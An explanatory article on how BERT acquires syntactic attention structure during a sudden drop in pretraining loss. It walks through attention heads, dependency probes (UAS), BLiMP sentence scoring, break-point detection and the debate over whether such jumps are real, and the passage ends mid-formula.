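# Syntax acquisition and sudden loss drops in masked language model pretraining

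## What do masked language models learn, and what is syntactic attention?

A masked language model is a neural network that learns language by filling in hidden words. BERT, which Google published in 2018, is the standard example. Partway through BERT's training, its prediction error, or loss, drops steeply within a short period. During that drop, some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, begin to link words to their grammatical partners, such as an object to its verb. Soon afterwards, the model gets better at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

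Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) described this sequence in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They then retrained BERT with a penalty or a reward on those links to test whether the grammatical ability depends on them. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found that such heads also appear abruptly in a smaller BERT as the amount of training text grows.

### Filling in hidden words

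If we hide the last word of "Birds build ugly nests", the model receives "Birds build ugly ___" and has to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, which are whole words or fragments of rarer words.

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) chose 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. Chen and colleagues used sequences of 512 tokens, which gives about 77 tokens to predict in each. The original recipe replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask marker, replaces 10% with a random token and leaves 10% unchanged, and the model must predict the original token in every case. The recipe uses this mixture because the mask marker never appears in the text on which people later use the model, and a network trained to predict only at mask markers would be poorly prepared for that text.

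The loss for one hidden word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the model gives "nests" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6, and if the model gave all 30,000 tokens equal probability, it would be 10.3. The masked language model (MLM) loss is the average over all the hidden words. When it falls by 1, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct words grows by a factor of about 2.7.

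BERT predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. If the hidden word is "ugly", the input is "Birds build ___ nests", and the noun on the right makes an adjective likely. A model that reads only from left to right, such as OpenAI's GPT, would have only "Birds build" and might reasonably continue with "nests". Devlin and colleagues point out that reading in both directions creates a problem. Over several layers, information about a word could travel to its neighbours and back, so that the word would indirectly "see itself". Hiding the word from the input prevents this.

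The model trains on raw text, with no grammatical labels and no objective specific to grammar, but grammar still helps it fill some of the gaps. In "The birds near the river ___ ugly nests", the missing verb should be "build" rather than "builds", because its subject is "birds" and not the nearer noun "river". A model that can find the subject will put more probability on the right form. Many other gaps can be filled using word association. In a passage that mentions birds, eggs and twigs, "nests" is a good guess regardless of word order. The loss can therefore fall a long way on word association alone, and it is not obvious in advance when, or even whether, the model will learn sentence structure.

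(The original BERT also had a second training task, which was to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. The sudden drop concerns the masked-word loss.)

### How attention works

BERT is a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. In BERT-base, each token enters the network as a vector of 768 numbers, which 12 layers revise in turn. In each layer, attention mixes information between words, and then a feed-forward network processes each word's vector separately. Because only attention moves information between words, the network can use a relation between two words, such as "nests" and "ugly", only if some attention head moves information from one to the other.

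A head starts by computing three shorter vectors for each word: a query, a key and a value. It gets each of them by multiplying the word's vector by a matrix of numbers that training adjusts. To update word *i*, the head takes the dot product of that word's query with the key of every word *j* in the sequence. This gives one score per word. The head divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, which stops them growing too large for training to work well, and converts them into weights with the softmax function:

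$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights are all positive, and those from any one word sum to one. The head's output for word *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose, for example, that for the word "ugly" the scores are 0 for "birds", 1 for "build", 0 for "ugly" itself and 3 for "nests". Softmax turns them into weights of 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81. Most of the new information that "ugly" receives through this head is then about "nests", and researchers would say that "ugly" attends to "nests". Because the weights add up to 1, more attention to one word means less for the others.

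BERT-base has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and each head has its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head averages everything it collects, which blurs different kinds of information together, while separate heads can keep them apart. They also looked at the attention weights in their translation model and noted that many heads seemed to behave in ways related to sentence structure.

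The formula above includes the words' vectors but not their positions. If the sentence were shuffled, each word would receive the same output as before, so the network could not distinguish "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs". Transformers fix this by adding position information at the input. BERT has a separate vector, called a position embedding, for each place in the sequence, and adds it to the vector of the token in that place. Word order is therefore available from the start of training, but the network has to learn to use it because the matrices inside the heads start out random.

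### Dependency trees

The grammatical links come from linguistics. Dependency grammar describes a sentence as a set of directed links between pairs of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, open their chapter on it with a passage from the French linguist Lucien Tesnière, who wrote in 1959 that the connections between words form the scaffolding of the sentence. Each word depends on exactly one other word, its parent. The exception is the root, usually the main verb, which has no parent. Every link also has a name for the kind of relation it is:

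| Word | Parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | build | subject (nsubj) |
| build | none | root |
| ugly | nests | adjectival modifier (amod) |
| nests | build | object (obj) |

The abbreviations belong to Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme. Much of the research on BERT measures attention against an older scheme, Stanford Dependencies, in which the object relation goes by "dobj". A word has one parent but may have several dependents, as "build" does here. The syntactic neighbours of "nests" are its parent "build" and its dependent "ugly", and Chen and colleagues use almost the same example to make the connection with masked words: a model that has to fill in "nests" will probably rely heavily on exactly those two. (Linguists often call the parent the "head" of the link. "Parent" is the safer word when attention heads are also in the discussion.)

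Dependency links can connect words at any distance. In "Birds that live near the river build ugly nests", the parent of "Birds" is "build", six words later, while the parent of "ugly" is "nests", the next word. Because English adjectives so often come just before their nouns, an attention head that always pointed to the next word would match many adjective links without tracking grammar. A head's matches are therefore weak evidence that it tracks grammar unless it outperforms simple rules like this one.

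### What a specialised head looks like

One head might specialise in adjectival modifiers. It would put most of each adjective's weight on the noun that the adjective modifies, whether that noun is the next word or three words later. Verbs and prepositions have no such noun, but their weights must still add up to one. In BERT, this weight often goes to a separator token that marks the end of a passage, which Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, interpret as a way for the head to do nothing. Another head might link objects to their verbs, putting the weight from "nests" on "build". The strongest weights from these two heads would give two of the three links in the example tree.

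Real heads are less consistent, but some come close. In one head of a fully trained BERT, Clark and colleagues found that direct objects attended most strongly to their own verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word two places to the left. The best head for subjects was right only 58.5% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the best fixed rule, and no single head was accurate on syntax as a whole.

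Chen and colleagues call this tendency to form heads that specialise in particular syntactic relations *syntactic attention structure* (SAS). SAS is a property of the whole model, because the relations are spread over many heads, and a model can have more or less of it. A model has essentially none at the start of training, so researchers can study when it develops and how quickly.

Specialised attention heads line up with grammatical relations, in the best cases much better than fixed rules do, but meaning affects them too. McGee, Zhang and Blank (2026), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, repeated the search for these heads and got nearly the same figure for direct objects in BERT, 86.47% against a baseline of 39.78%. They also found specialised heads in the left-to-right models GPT-2 and Llama 2. They then wrote 50 pairs of sentences for each relation,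 keeping the structure the same and changing only the plausibility. In one pair, the first sentence had a guide showing a visitor a sculpture, and the second had the guide showing a sculpture a visitor. A head that responded to grammar alone should give the same weights in both. In BERT, the attention between the linked words was significantly weaker in the implausible version for four of the six relations tested.

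### Training runs and checkpoints

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from raw text. BERT's text was a collection of books and the English Wikipedia, totaling 3.3 billion words. At each step, the training program runs a batch of passages through the network, computes the loss and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Chen and colleagues used batches of 256 passages, or about 131,000 tokens per step.

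A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at a particular training step, so a series of checkpoints lets researchers measure when some property appeared. A random seed is a number that sets the random elements of a training run, such as the starting weights. Repeating the run with other seeds helps show whether an event happens regularly or only by chance. Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage of training for the pretrained model, using labelled examples of a specific task, such as answering questions about a paragraph.

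### Why the case drew interest

A language model's loss usually falls smoothly during training. Research on scaling laws describes the loss as falling by a power law as the training data grows, so each doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same fraction. Particular skills can still appear abruptly under a smooth curve, because the loss averages over a huge number of predictions and one new skill affects only a few of them. Sudden drops in the loss itself are much rarer. A steep drop suggests that predictions have improved for a large share of the masked words at about the same time, and in BERT it coincided with a change inside the network that people can interpret.

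Researchers had studied these heads in fully trained models, from which they couldn't tell when a head formed or whether the model needed it to learn anything. Removing specialised heads from a trained model does more damage than removing other heads, but this doesn't establish that the model needed them to learn. Chen and colleagues draw an analogy with biology, where some traits are side effects that never had a function, as may be true of the human chin, and others are leftovers, like the tailbone. A head could form early and lose its purpose, yet become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it causes harm. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to watch the model while it learns and, better still, interfere with the head's formation to see which abilities fail to develop.

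Few studies of syntax in transformers use interventions. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on the subject that had appeared by July 2025. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, but only 19% of the studies used interventions, and most studies of internal mechanisms analyzed fully trained models. Intervening during pretraining takes a lot of compute, because every change to the training procedure requires a new run from scratch, and several runs to check that the result holds across seeds. BERT-base made this practical because it has only 110 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Chen and colleagues could pretrain it on a single node of Nvidia processors.

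## How are syntactic attention and grammatical ability measured?

Chen and colleagues measured both syntactic attention and grammatical ability at checkpoints throughout training. For syntactic attention, they used the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), calculated from the attention weights. For grammatical ability, they used BLiMP, a test made of pairs of English sentences. They then used a formula to find the training step at which each score's curve bends most sharply.

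### From attention weights to UAS

The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) comes from research on parsers, programs that work out a sentence's dependency tree. It is the share of words for which the parser picks the right parent. "Unlabeled" means the parser does not have to name the relation. BERT does not output a tree, so Chen and colleagues adapted a probe from Clark and colleagues that treats strong attention between two words as a guess that one is the parent of the other.

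The probe first converts attention between tokens into attention between words, because dependency trees link whole words and BERT's tokenizer splits some words into pieces (about 8% of them in the newspaper text that Clark and colleagues used). Attention to a split word is the sum over its pieces, and attention from a split word is the average over them, so the weights from each word still add up to one. For example, "nests" may be split into "nest" and "s". If "ugly" puts 0.5 on "nest" and 0.2 on "s", it puts 0.7 on "nests". If "nest" puts 0.6 on "build" and "s" puts 0.4 on it, then "nests" puts 0.5 on "build".

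Next, each head makes a guess for each word. For word $x_i$, the head in layer $l$ with number $h$ picks the other word with the largest weight in either direction:

$$f_{h,l}(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j}\ \max\left(\alpha_{ij}^{(h,l)},\ \alpha_{ji}^{(h,l)}\right)$$

Here is an invented head A reading "Birds build ugly nests". Each row shows how one word distributes its attention.

| From | to Birds | to build | to ugly | to nests | to separator |
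|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| build | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| ugly | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| nests | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

We ignore the separator and each word's attention to itself. The strongest link for "Birds" is with "build" (0.30), which is its parent. The strongest link for "ugly" is with "nests" (0.70), which is also correct. The strongest link for "nests" is with "ugly" (0.70, because "ugly" attends strongly to "nests"), ahead of "build" (0.20) and "Birds" (0.10). This prediction is wrong, since the parent of "nests" is "build". The root, "build", has no parent to predict.

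The mistake comes from counting attention in both directions at once. If we counted only the attention that each word sends out, we would link "nests" to "build" and head A would get all three links right. Clark and colleagues tested the two directions separately, so their accuracies are not quite comparable to Chen and colleagues' UAS figures.

The probe then chooses the best head for each relation. Write $R$ for the set of all word pairs $(x_i, x_j)$ in the test text that have a given relation, with $x_j$ as the parent:

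$$\hat{h}_R = \arg\max_{f_{h,l}} \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(x_i,x_j)\in R} \mathbb{1}\left[f_{h,l}(x_i) = x_j\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a head B puts 0.80 of the attention from "nests" on "build" but guesses wrongly for "Birds" and "ugly". Head A then represents subjects and adjectival modifiers, and head B represents objects. Finally, the probe pools the hits of the chosen heads over all relations:

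$$\text{UAS} = \frac{\sum_{R}\sum_{(x_i,x_j)\in R} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{h}_R(x_i) = x_j\right]}{\sum_R |R|}$$

In the example, UAS is 3/3, or 1.00, although head A alone scores 0.67 and head B alone 0.33. A UAS that uses one head for every relation cannot exceed this pooled score on the same text. Every word pair counts equally, so common relations affect the score more than rare ones. Chen and colleagues calculated UAS on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a corpus whose syntactic annotations had been converted by software to Stanford Dependencies.

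### What the probe finds in a finished BERT

Clark and colleagues used this kind of probe to get their figures for direct objects and subjects in the finished BERT-base. They tested other relations in the same way, again comparing the best head with the best fixed-offset rule, which always picks the word at a set distance. A selection, in percent:

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-offset rule |
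|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the" in "the nest") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Passive auxiliary ("was" in "was built") | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjectival modifier | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Verb particle ("up" in "give up") | 99.1 | 91.4 |

The particle head has the highest accuracy in the table, but it is poor evidence of grammar because a rule that always picks the previous word is right 91.4% of the time. The head for nouns that modify nouns beats its rule by only 0.2 points. The heads for determiners and for objects of prepositions are much stronger evidence because they beat their rules by more than 40 points.

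When Clark and colleagues used a single attention head to predict all relations, the best head scored 34.5 UAS, compared with 26.3 for a right-branching baseline, which makes every word depend on the next one. They therefore also trained a small classifier to combine all 144 heads. It scored 61 UAS using attention weights alone and 77 when it also used word vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. The same classifier scored 30 on a BERT with mostly random weights. A network that used just GloVe vectors and the distance between words scored 58, so much of the 77 doesn't require attention weights. The remaining 19 points are still a large gain, which suggests that the heads jointly encode more syntax than any single head.

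Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar probe on the larger BERT, which has 384 heads, and on its successor RoBERTa. The best head in the uncased BERT scored 86.4% on objects and 60.7% on subjects, compared with 40.5% and 40.4% for the positional rule. But when they built complete trees from the weights of single heads, the trees barely beat the right-branching baseline. They think inspecting attention directly may miss much of the syntax that these models have learned. A low UAS is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks syntactic knowledge.

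### How far to trust the score

Choosing the best head inflates its score, because Chen and colleagues chose the heads and scored them on the same documents. If 144 heads guessed at random, each with a 5% chance of finding the right parent, the luckiest head would probably get four right out of 20 examples and score 20%. With 2,000 examples, it would score a little over 6%. The bias is therefore mainly a problem for rare relations. Htut and colleagues measured this effect in a BERT with random weights, where the best heads scored 16.8% on subjects and 12.9% on objects, far below the scores in the trained network. Selection also inflates the score at every checkpoint, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden jump.

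The probe also needs labeled text, because the relation between a word and its parent determines which head's prediction is scored. It therefore can't parse new text without labels. The best head for a relation may change from one checkpoint to the next, so a steady UAS does not mean that the same heads continue to best match the same relations.

A more serious worry is that a network could raise its UAS by learning only to look at nearby words. Among the most common relations that Clark and colleagues list, the best fixed offset is right between 34.6% and 71.5% of the time. The two-way rule of Chen and colleagues limits this somewhat. If a head puts all its attention on the next word, each word's left and right neighbours tie, because the word attends fully to its right neighbour and its left neighbour attends fully to it. But heads that favour nearby words less rigidly can still get some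 relations right, and UAS alone does not distinguish them from heads that track grammar.

Even a correct link may carry little information, because a word's contribution to a head's output depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.8, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 10 contributes one of length 2. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, the separator token receives more than half of all attention, yet Clark and colleagues calculated that small changes in this attention have very little effect on the model's loss.

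### Does attention explain anything?

These doubts are part of a wider dispute, in which Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights do not generally show why a model made a prediction. They mostly tested recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then summarise it with a single layer of attention. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, heavily weighted words should also be important by other measures, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

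Neither held up well. On a set of movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative attention weights that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative review, the network had attended strongly to the word "waste". Moving the attention to other words, including "was", left the prediction at 0.01, which means strongly negative.

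Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained network had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention layer from the rest of the network and inserted the weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought the standard was too strict, because attention can be one valid explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

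They ran their own tests on the same kind of network. On one news dataset, replacing attention with equal weights barely reduced the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention contributed so little there that they could not use the dataset to settle the question. In a harder test, they took attention weights from a trained network and used them in a simpler one that processed each word in isolation. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, the simpler network scored 0.753 with these weights and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored 0.503 with weights from a network trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The original weights evidently contained useful information about which words mattered. On anemia records, though, the alternative weights worked just as well as the originals.

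Part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the participants mostly meant a faithful ranking of the input words by their responsibility for a prediction, and that other methods are designed to compute this. Clark and colleagues instead wanted to know what the network had learned, and a head that tracks grammatical objects is evidence about that even if the network does not always use it. This seems a fair defence of UAS as a description of what the network has learned, but showing that the network relies on the heads requires an intervention.

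*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveyed an already large literature on this dispute, and *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) still describes the question as debated. To address it, the 2026 paper replaces heads with small programs and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a causal test to heads that specialise in syntax by disrupting them. On one of two measures, this affected syntactic predictions significantly more than disrupting random heads did. On the other, it did not, apparently because the information could also reach the output by other routes.

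### BLiMP

BLiMP tests what the model does with sentences and ignores its internal workings. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, built 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is acceptable:

| Area | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
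| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. |

On BLiMP, a model is correct on a pair of sentences if it scores the acceptable one higher, so guessing gives 50%. Individual people agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time, and the majority vote of 20 people agreed 96.4% of the time. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, scored 61.2% overall. It got 79.5% on irregular verb forms but only 36.9% on ellipsis, which is worse than guessing. A modest rise above 50% during training could therefore come from statistics about short word sequences alone.

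Warstadt and colleagues generated the sentences from templates written by linguists. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises these sentences for lacking structural variety and often having implausible meanings. The implausibility matters less, because both sentences in a pair are usually equally odd. The lack of variety is more serious, since a model may succeed on one template without having learned the general rule. Warstadt and colleagues found, for example, that their models could mostly detect when a clause after a word like "what" lacked a necessary gap, but failed when a clause after "that" contained a gap it shouldn't have. They warn against treating a good score in one area as proof of human-like knowledge.

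BLiMP also covers more than dependency structure. For example, it tests whether a model can distinguish verbs that take an object from verbs that don't, using unacceptable phrases such as "boasting Mark". The average score is best read as a broad measure of grammatical ability, some of which may have little to do with syntactic attention.

### Scoring a sentence with BERT

A left-to-right model gives a sentence a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. BERT cannot do this, because it predicts each word from both sides. Chen and colleagues used the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), as Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, had done. The procedure hides one token, records the log-probability that BERT gives to the correct token, restores it and moves on to the next. The score is the sum:

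$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence with token $i$ hidden. For "These patients do respect themselves", BERT first predicts "These" from "___ patients do respect themselves", then "patients" from "These ___ do respect themselves", and so on to the last word. It then does the same for "These patients do respect himself". In the example that Chen and colleagues give, the acceptable sentence scores -0.8 and the unacceptable one -6.0. Since -0.8 is higher, BERT gets the pair right. (They call these figures averages, while their formula gives a sum. For two sentences with the same number of tokens, the order is the same either way.)

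PLL measures how well the words of a sentence fit together, which can differ greatly from how likely the sentence is. Salazar and colleagues illustrate this with "San Francisco". The left-to-right model GPT-2 gives it a log-probability of -8.693, mostly because "San" is an unlikely first word. RoBERTa gives it a PLL of -1.006, because "San" is almost certain once "Francisco" is visible. This is an advantage when testing grammar, because rare words lower the score less. Using PLL, Salazar and colleagues found that the fully trained BERT-base scores 84.2% on BLiMP.

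Masking one token at a time gives words that consist of several tokens too high a score. For example, the tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and "so" is easy to guess when the other two pieces are visible. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, fixed this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. The correction raised BERT-base's accuracy on BLiMP from 84.2% to 84.7%, a change too small to matter much when measuring a steep rise during training.

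BLiMP accuracy can also stay constant while the loss falls. If training makes both sentences in a pair more probable by the same factor, the loss improves but their ranking stays the same. The gap between their probabilities can narrow gradually, but accuracy changes only when the ranking flips, which is why Chen and colleagues also checked continuous versions of their measures.

### Finding the break

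To date a sudden change, Chen and colleagues compare how much a measure $f$ changes just after a training step $t$ with how much it changed just before. In symbols, the two changes are:

$$\text{after}(t) = f(t+\Delta) - f(t), \qquad \text{before}(t) = f(t) - f(t-\Delta)$$

The break is the step $t$ at which $\text{after}(t) - \text{before}(t)$ is largest.

The distance $\Delta$ is a fixed number of training steps. Suppose UAS is 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40 at three successive checkpoints $\Delta$ steps apart. At the middle checkpoint the formula gives (0.40 - 0.12) - (0.12 - 0.10) = 0.26. If UAS had climbed evenly, from 0.10 to 0.25 to 0.40, the result would be zero. The formula thus measures acceleration, and the break it identifies is the start of a rapid rise, which may come well before the curve peaks. The break in UAS is called the structure onset, and the break in BLiMP accuracy is called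 the capabilities onset.

For a falling curve such as the loss, the sign has to be reversed. Suppose the losses at four successive checkpoints are 6.0, 5.9, 4.0 and 3.9. The formula gives (4.0 - 5.9) - (5.9 - 6.0) = -1.8 at 5.9, where the drop starts, and +1.8 at 4.0, where it ends. Without the sign change, we would identify the end of the drop as its start.

The step the formula returns also depends on $\Delta$ and on how often the researchers saved checkpoints. A small $\Delta$ can pick up random fluctuations, and a large one can merge two separate changes. Where a checkpoint is missing, Chen and colleagues estimate its value from the checkpoints they have. The formula returns a step even for a smooth curve, because the expression always has a maximum somewhere. The size of the bend therefore matters as well as when it occurs.

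## What happens when the loss suddenly drops?

Between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps into BERT's training, the loss falls steeply. UAS rises sharply at the start of this fall, then levels off while the loss keeps falling and BLiMP accuracy begins to climb. Chen and colleagues (2023, revised 2025) saw the same order in three runs with different seeds.

### The training run

The training text included books from BookCorpus and a May 2020 copy of English Wikipedia. The training recipe largely followed that of MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT-base models that differ in their random seeds. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, rose to a peak of 0.0001 over the first 10,000 steps (the warm-up) and then declined linearly.

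The training schedule was a million steps long, but Chen and colleagues analysed only the first 300,000 because longer runs often became numerically unstable. Fixing an unstable run meant restarting it or changing the number format, and either fix can cause an abrupt change unrelated to learning.

The paper puts the amount of text after 100,000 steps at about 13 million tokens. This must be a slip, because 100,000 steps of 256 passages, each 512 tokens long, give about 13 billion:

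$$256 \times 512 \times 100{,}000 = 13{,}107{,}200{,}000$$

At 131,072 tokens per step, 13 million tokens would cover only 100 steps. The paper's figure of 39 million tokens for 300,000 steps is also too low by a factor of 1,000.

By the same arithmetic, the model had trained on about 2.6 billion tokens when the drop began and 3.9 billion when it ended. If the corpus was about as large as the original BERT's 3.3 billion words, the model was still roughly on its first pass through the text.

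### The order of events

The table shows how the three measures change during training. The rounded values are approximate readings from the published curves, and the exact values are averages over the three seeds.

| Point in training | UAS | MLM loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | about 0.1 | high | about 0.5 |
| Structure onset | jumps towards 0.4 | begins to fall steeply | has not yet taken off |
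| Between the onsets | levels off | still falling steeply | has not yet taken off |
| Capabilities onset | roughly level | still falling, then levels off | begins to climb quickly |
| Step 100,000 | about 0.4 | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Step 300,000 | about 0.4 | 1.55 | 0.75 |

In all three runs, nearly all of the rise in UAS happens in one brief window. Afterwards, UAS is steadier in some seeds than in others. BLiMP accuracy is also almost flat after step 100,000, although the model continues to get better at its training task. The loss falls from 1.77 to 1.55, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct word rises from 0.17 to 0.21.

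The loss keeps falling after UAS stops rising, which suggests that better syntactic attention is not the only thing lowering it. Chen and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the model needs an internal representation of grammar before it can judge difficult sentences correctly. The order of events fits this interpretation, but it would also fit a single underlying change that affects attention quickly and sentence judgements slowly. They therefore suppressed and encouraged syntactic attention during training.

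Chen and colleagues also evaluated checkpoints on GLUE, a set of nine English tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on each task for three passes through the labelled examples. The average score improves abruptly at the structure onset, as do the scores on most of the individual tasks. The average is 0.74 at both step 100,000 and step 300,000.

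GLUE performance jumps together with the internal structure, and only BLiMP performance lags behind. Fine-tuning may be the reason, because it changes the weights and can exploit information that the pretrained model already holds but does not yet use when it fills in words. BLiMP tests the pretrained model as it is. Many GLUE tasks may also depend more on better word representations than on grammar.

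Another measurement suggests that the model is learning more than syntax at this point. Chen and colleagues cut a short segment from each of 1,000 documents, hid one token and recorded the probability the model gave it. At the structure onset, this probability jumps for every segment length they tried, up to about ten tokens of context. Two or three neighbouring tokens contain very little sentence structure, so the model must also be improving at local word patterns. The drop could therefore have other explanations, including that the model is learning to use word positions.

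### Complexity rises, then falls

Chen and colleagues also asked whether the network becomes simpler or more complex during the drop. Their main measure was intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a set of points varies. Points along a curved wire in a room have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is 1. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates but may vary in far fewer ways.

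They estimated it with the two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN), which needs only two distances for each point: $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest. If the points are spread evenly around each location in $d$ dimensions, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ follows a simple law:

$$P(\mu \le x) = 1 - x^{-d}$$

The law holds because the volume within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$. In one dimension, half of the points have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, the median ratio of the two distances is only $2^{1/10}$, or 1.07. The method finds the $d$ that best fits the observed ratios. Here the points were the vectors that BERT computes for a special token at the start of each passage, which people often use as a summary of the passage.

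Intrinsic dimension falls for most of training, with a steep drop just before the structure onset. It rises abruptly between the two onsets, then declines for the rest of the run.

The second measure approximates Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. Chen and colleagues used the squared length of the loss gradient, $\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. This measure also rose sharply while syntactic attention formed, then abruptly stopped rising at the capabilities onset and slowly declined.

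Chen and colleagues relate the pattern to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, in which a network first memorizes a lot of information about its data and then compresses it, discarding whatever does not help its predictions. They interpret the stretch between the onsets as memorization and the long decline afterwards as compression. The theory usually places memorization at the start of training, and they point out that a memorization phase in the middle is new. They also take the fall just before the structure onset as a sign that syntactic attention is a simple solution, of the kind that networks tend to find early.

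The Fisher measure adds less support than it seems to. Under plain gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the loss by approximately

$$L(\theta - \eta \nabla L) - L(\theta) \approx -\eta \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$$

A large squared gradient then means almost the same thing as a fast-falling loss. The link is looser for BERT because its optimizer, AdamW, rescales the step for each weight separately. The measure should still be high while the loss is dropping, whether or not the network is becoming more complex.

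Intrinsic dimension does not have this problem, but it describes only the vectors at a single position in each passage. A third common measure of complexity, the overall size of the weights, grows throughout training and starts growing faster at the capabilities onset, just when the other two begin to fall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complexity measures can rank the same models very differently.

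"Memorization" is also a strong word for what they observed. They did not test whether the model could reproduce passages from its training data, and it was on roughly its first pass through that data, so it would have seen most passages at most once. It is safer to say that the passage vectors vary in more directions for a while and then in fewer.

### Could the scoring create the jump?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that large language models gain some abilities abruptly as they grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with the best-known sceptical argument about these jumps, which is that many of them come from the metric. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their case, the probability of a correct answer may improve smoothly with scale, while a score with a threshold stays near zero and then jumps. When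 Schaeffer and colleagues plotted continuous measures, they found mostly smooth curves, although they allowed that some real discontinuities might exist.

*Brain in a Vat* (2023) reduces the mechanism to a function such as $x^n$. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it passes with probability $p^{10}$:

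| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 |

The values in the left column rise in equal steps, but most of the gain in the right column comes in the last two steps. Someone who tested only a few models could easily conclude that the ability appeared suddenly.

UAS and BLiMP accuracy both have thresholds. In UAS, a head scores 0 on a word until it gives the correct parent more attention than every other word. If the strongest competing word has a weight of 0.30 and the parent's weight rises from 0.29 to 0.31, the score for that word goes from 0 to 1. Averaging over thousands of words normally smooths this out, because different words cross the threshold at different times. But a network that has learned little may spread its attention almost evenly, leaving many words so close to a tie that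 a small, gradual change could push them across the threshold at once.

Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements without thresholds. In place of UAS, they recorded how much attention went to the correct word, whether or not it was the largest amount. In place of BLiMP accuracy, they used the relative probability of the acceptable sentence,

$$\frac{p}{p + \bar p}$$

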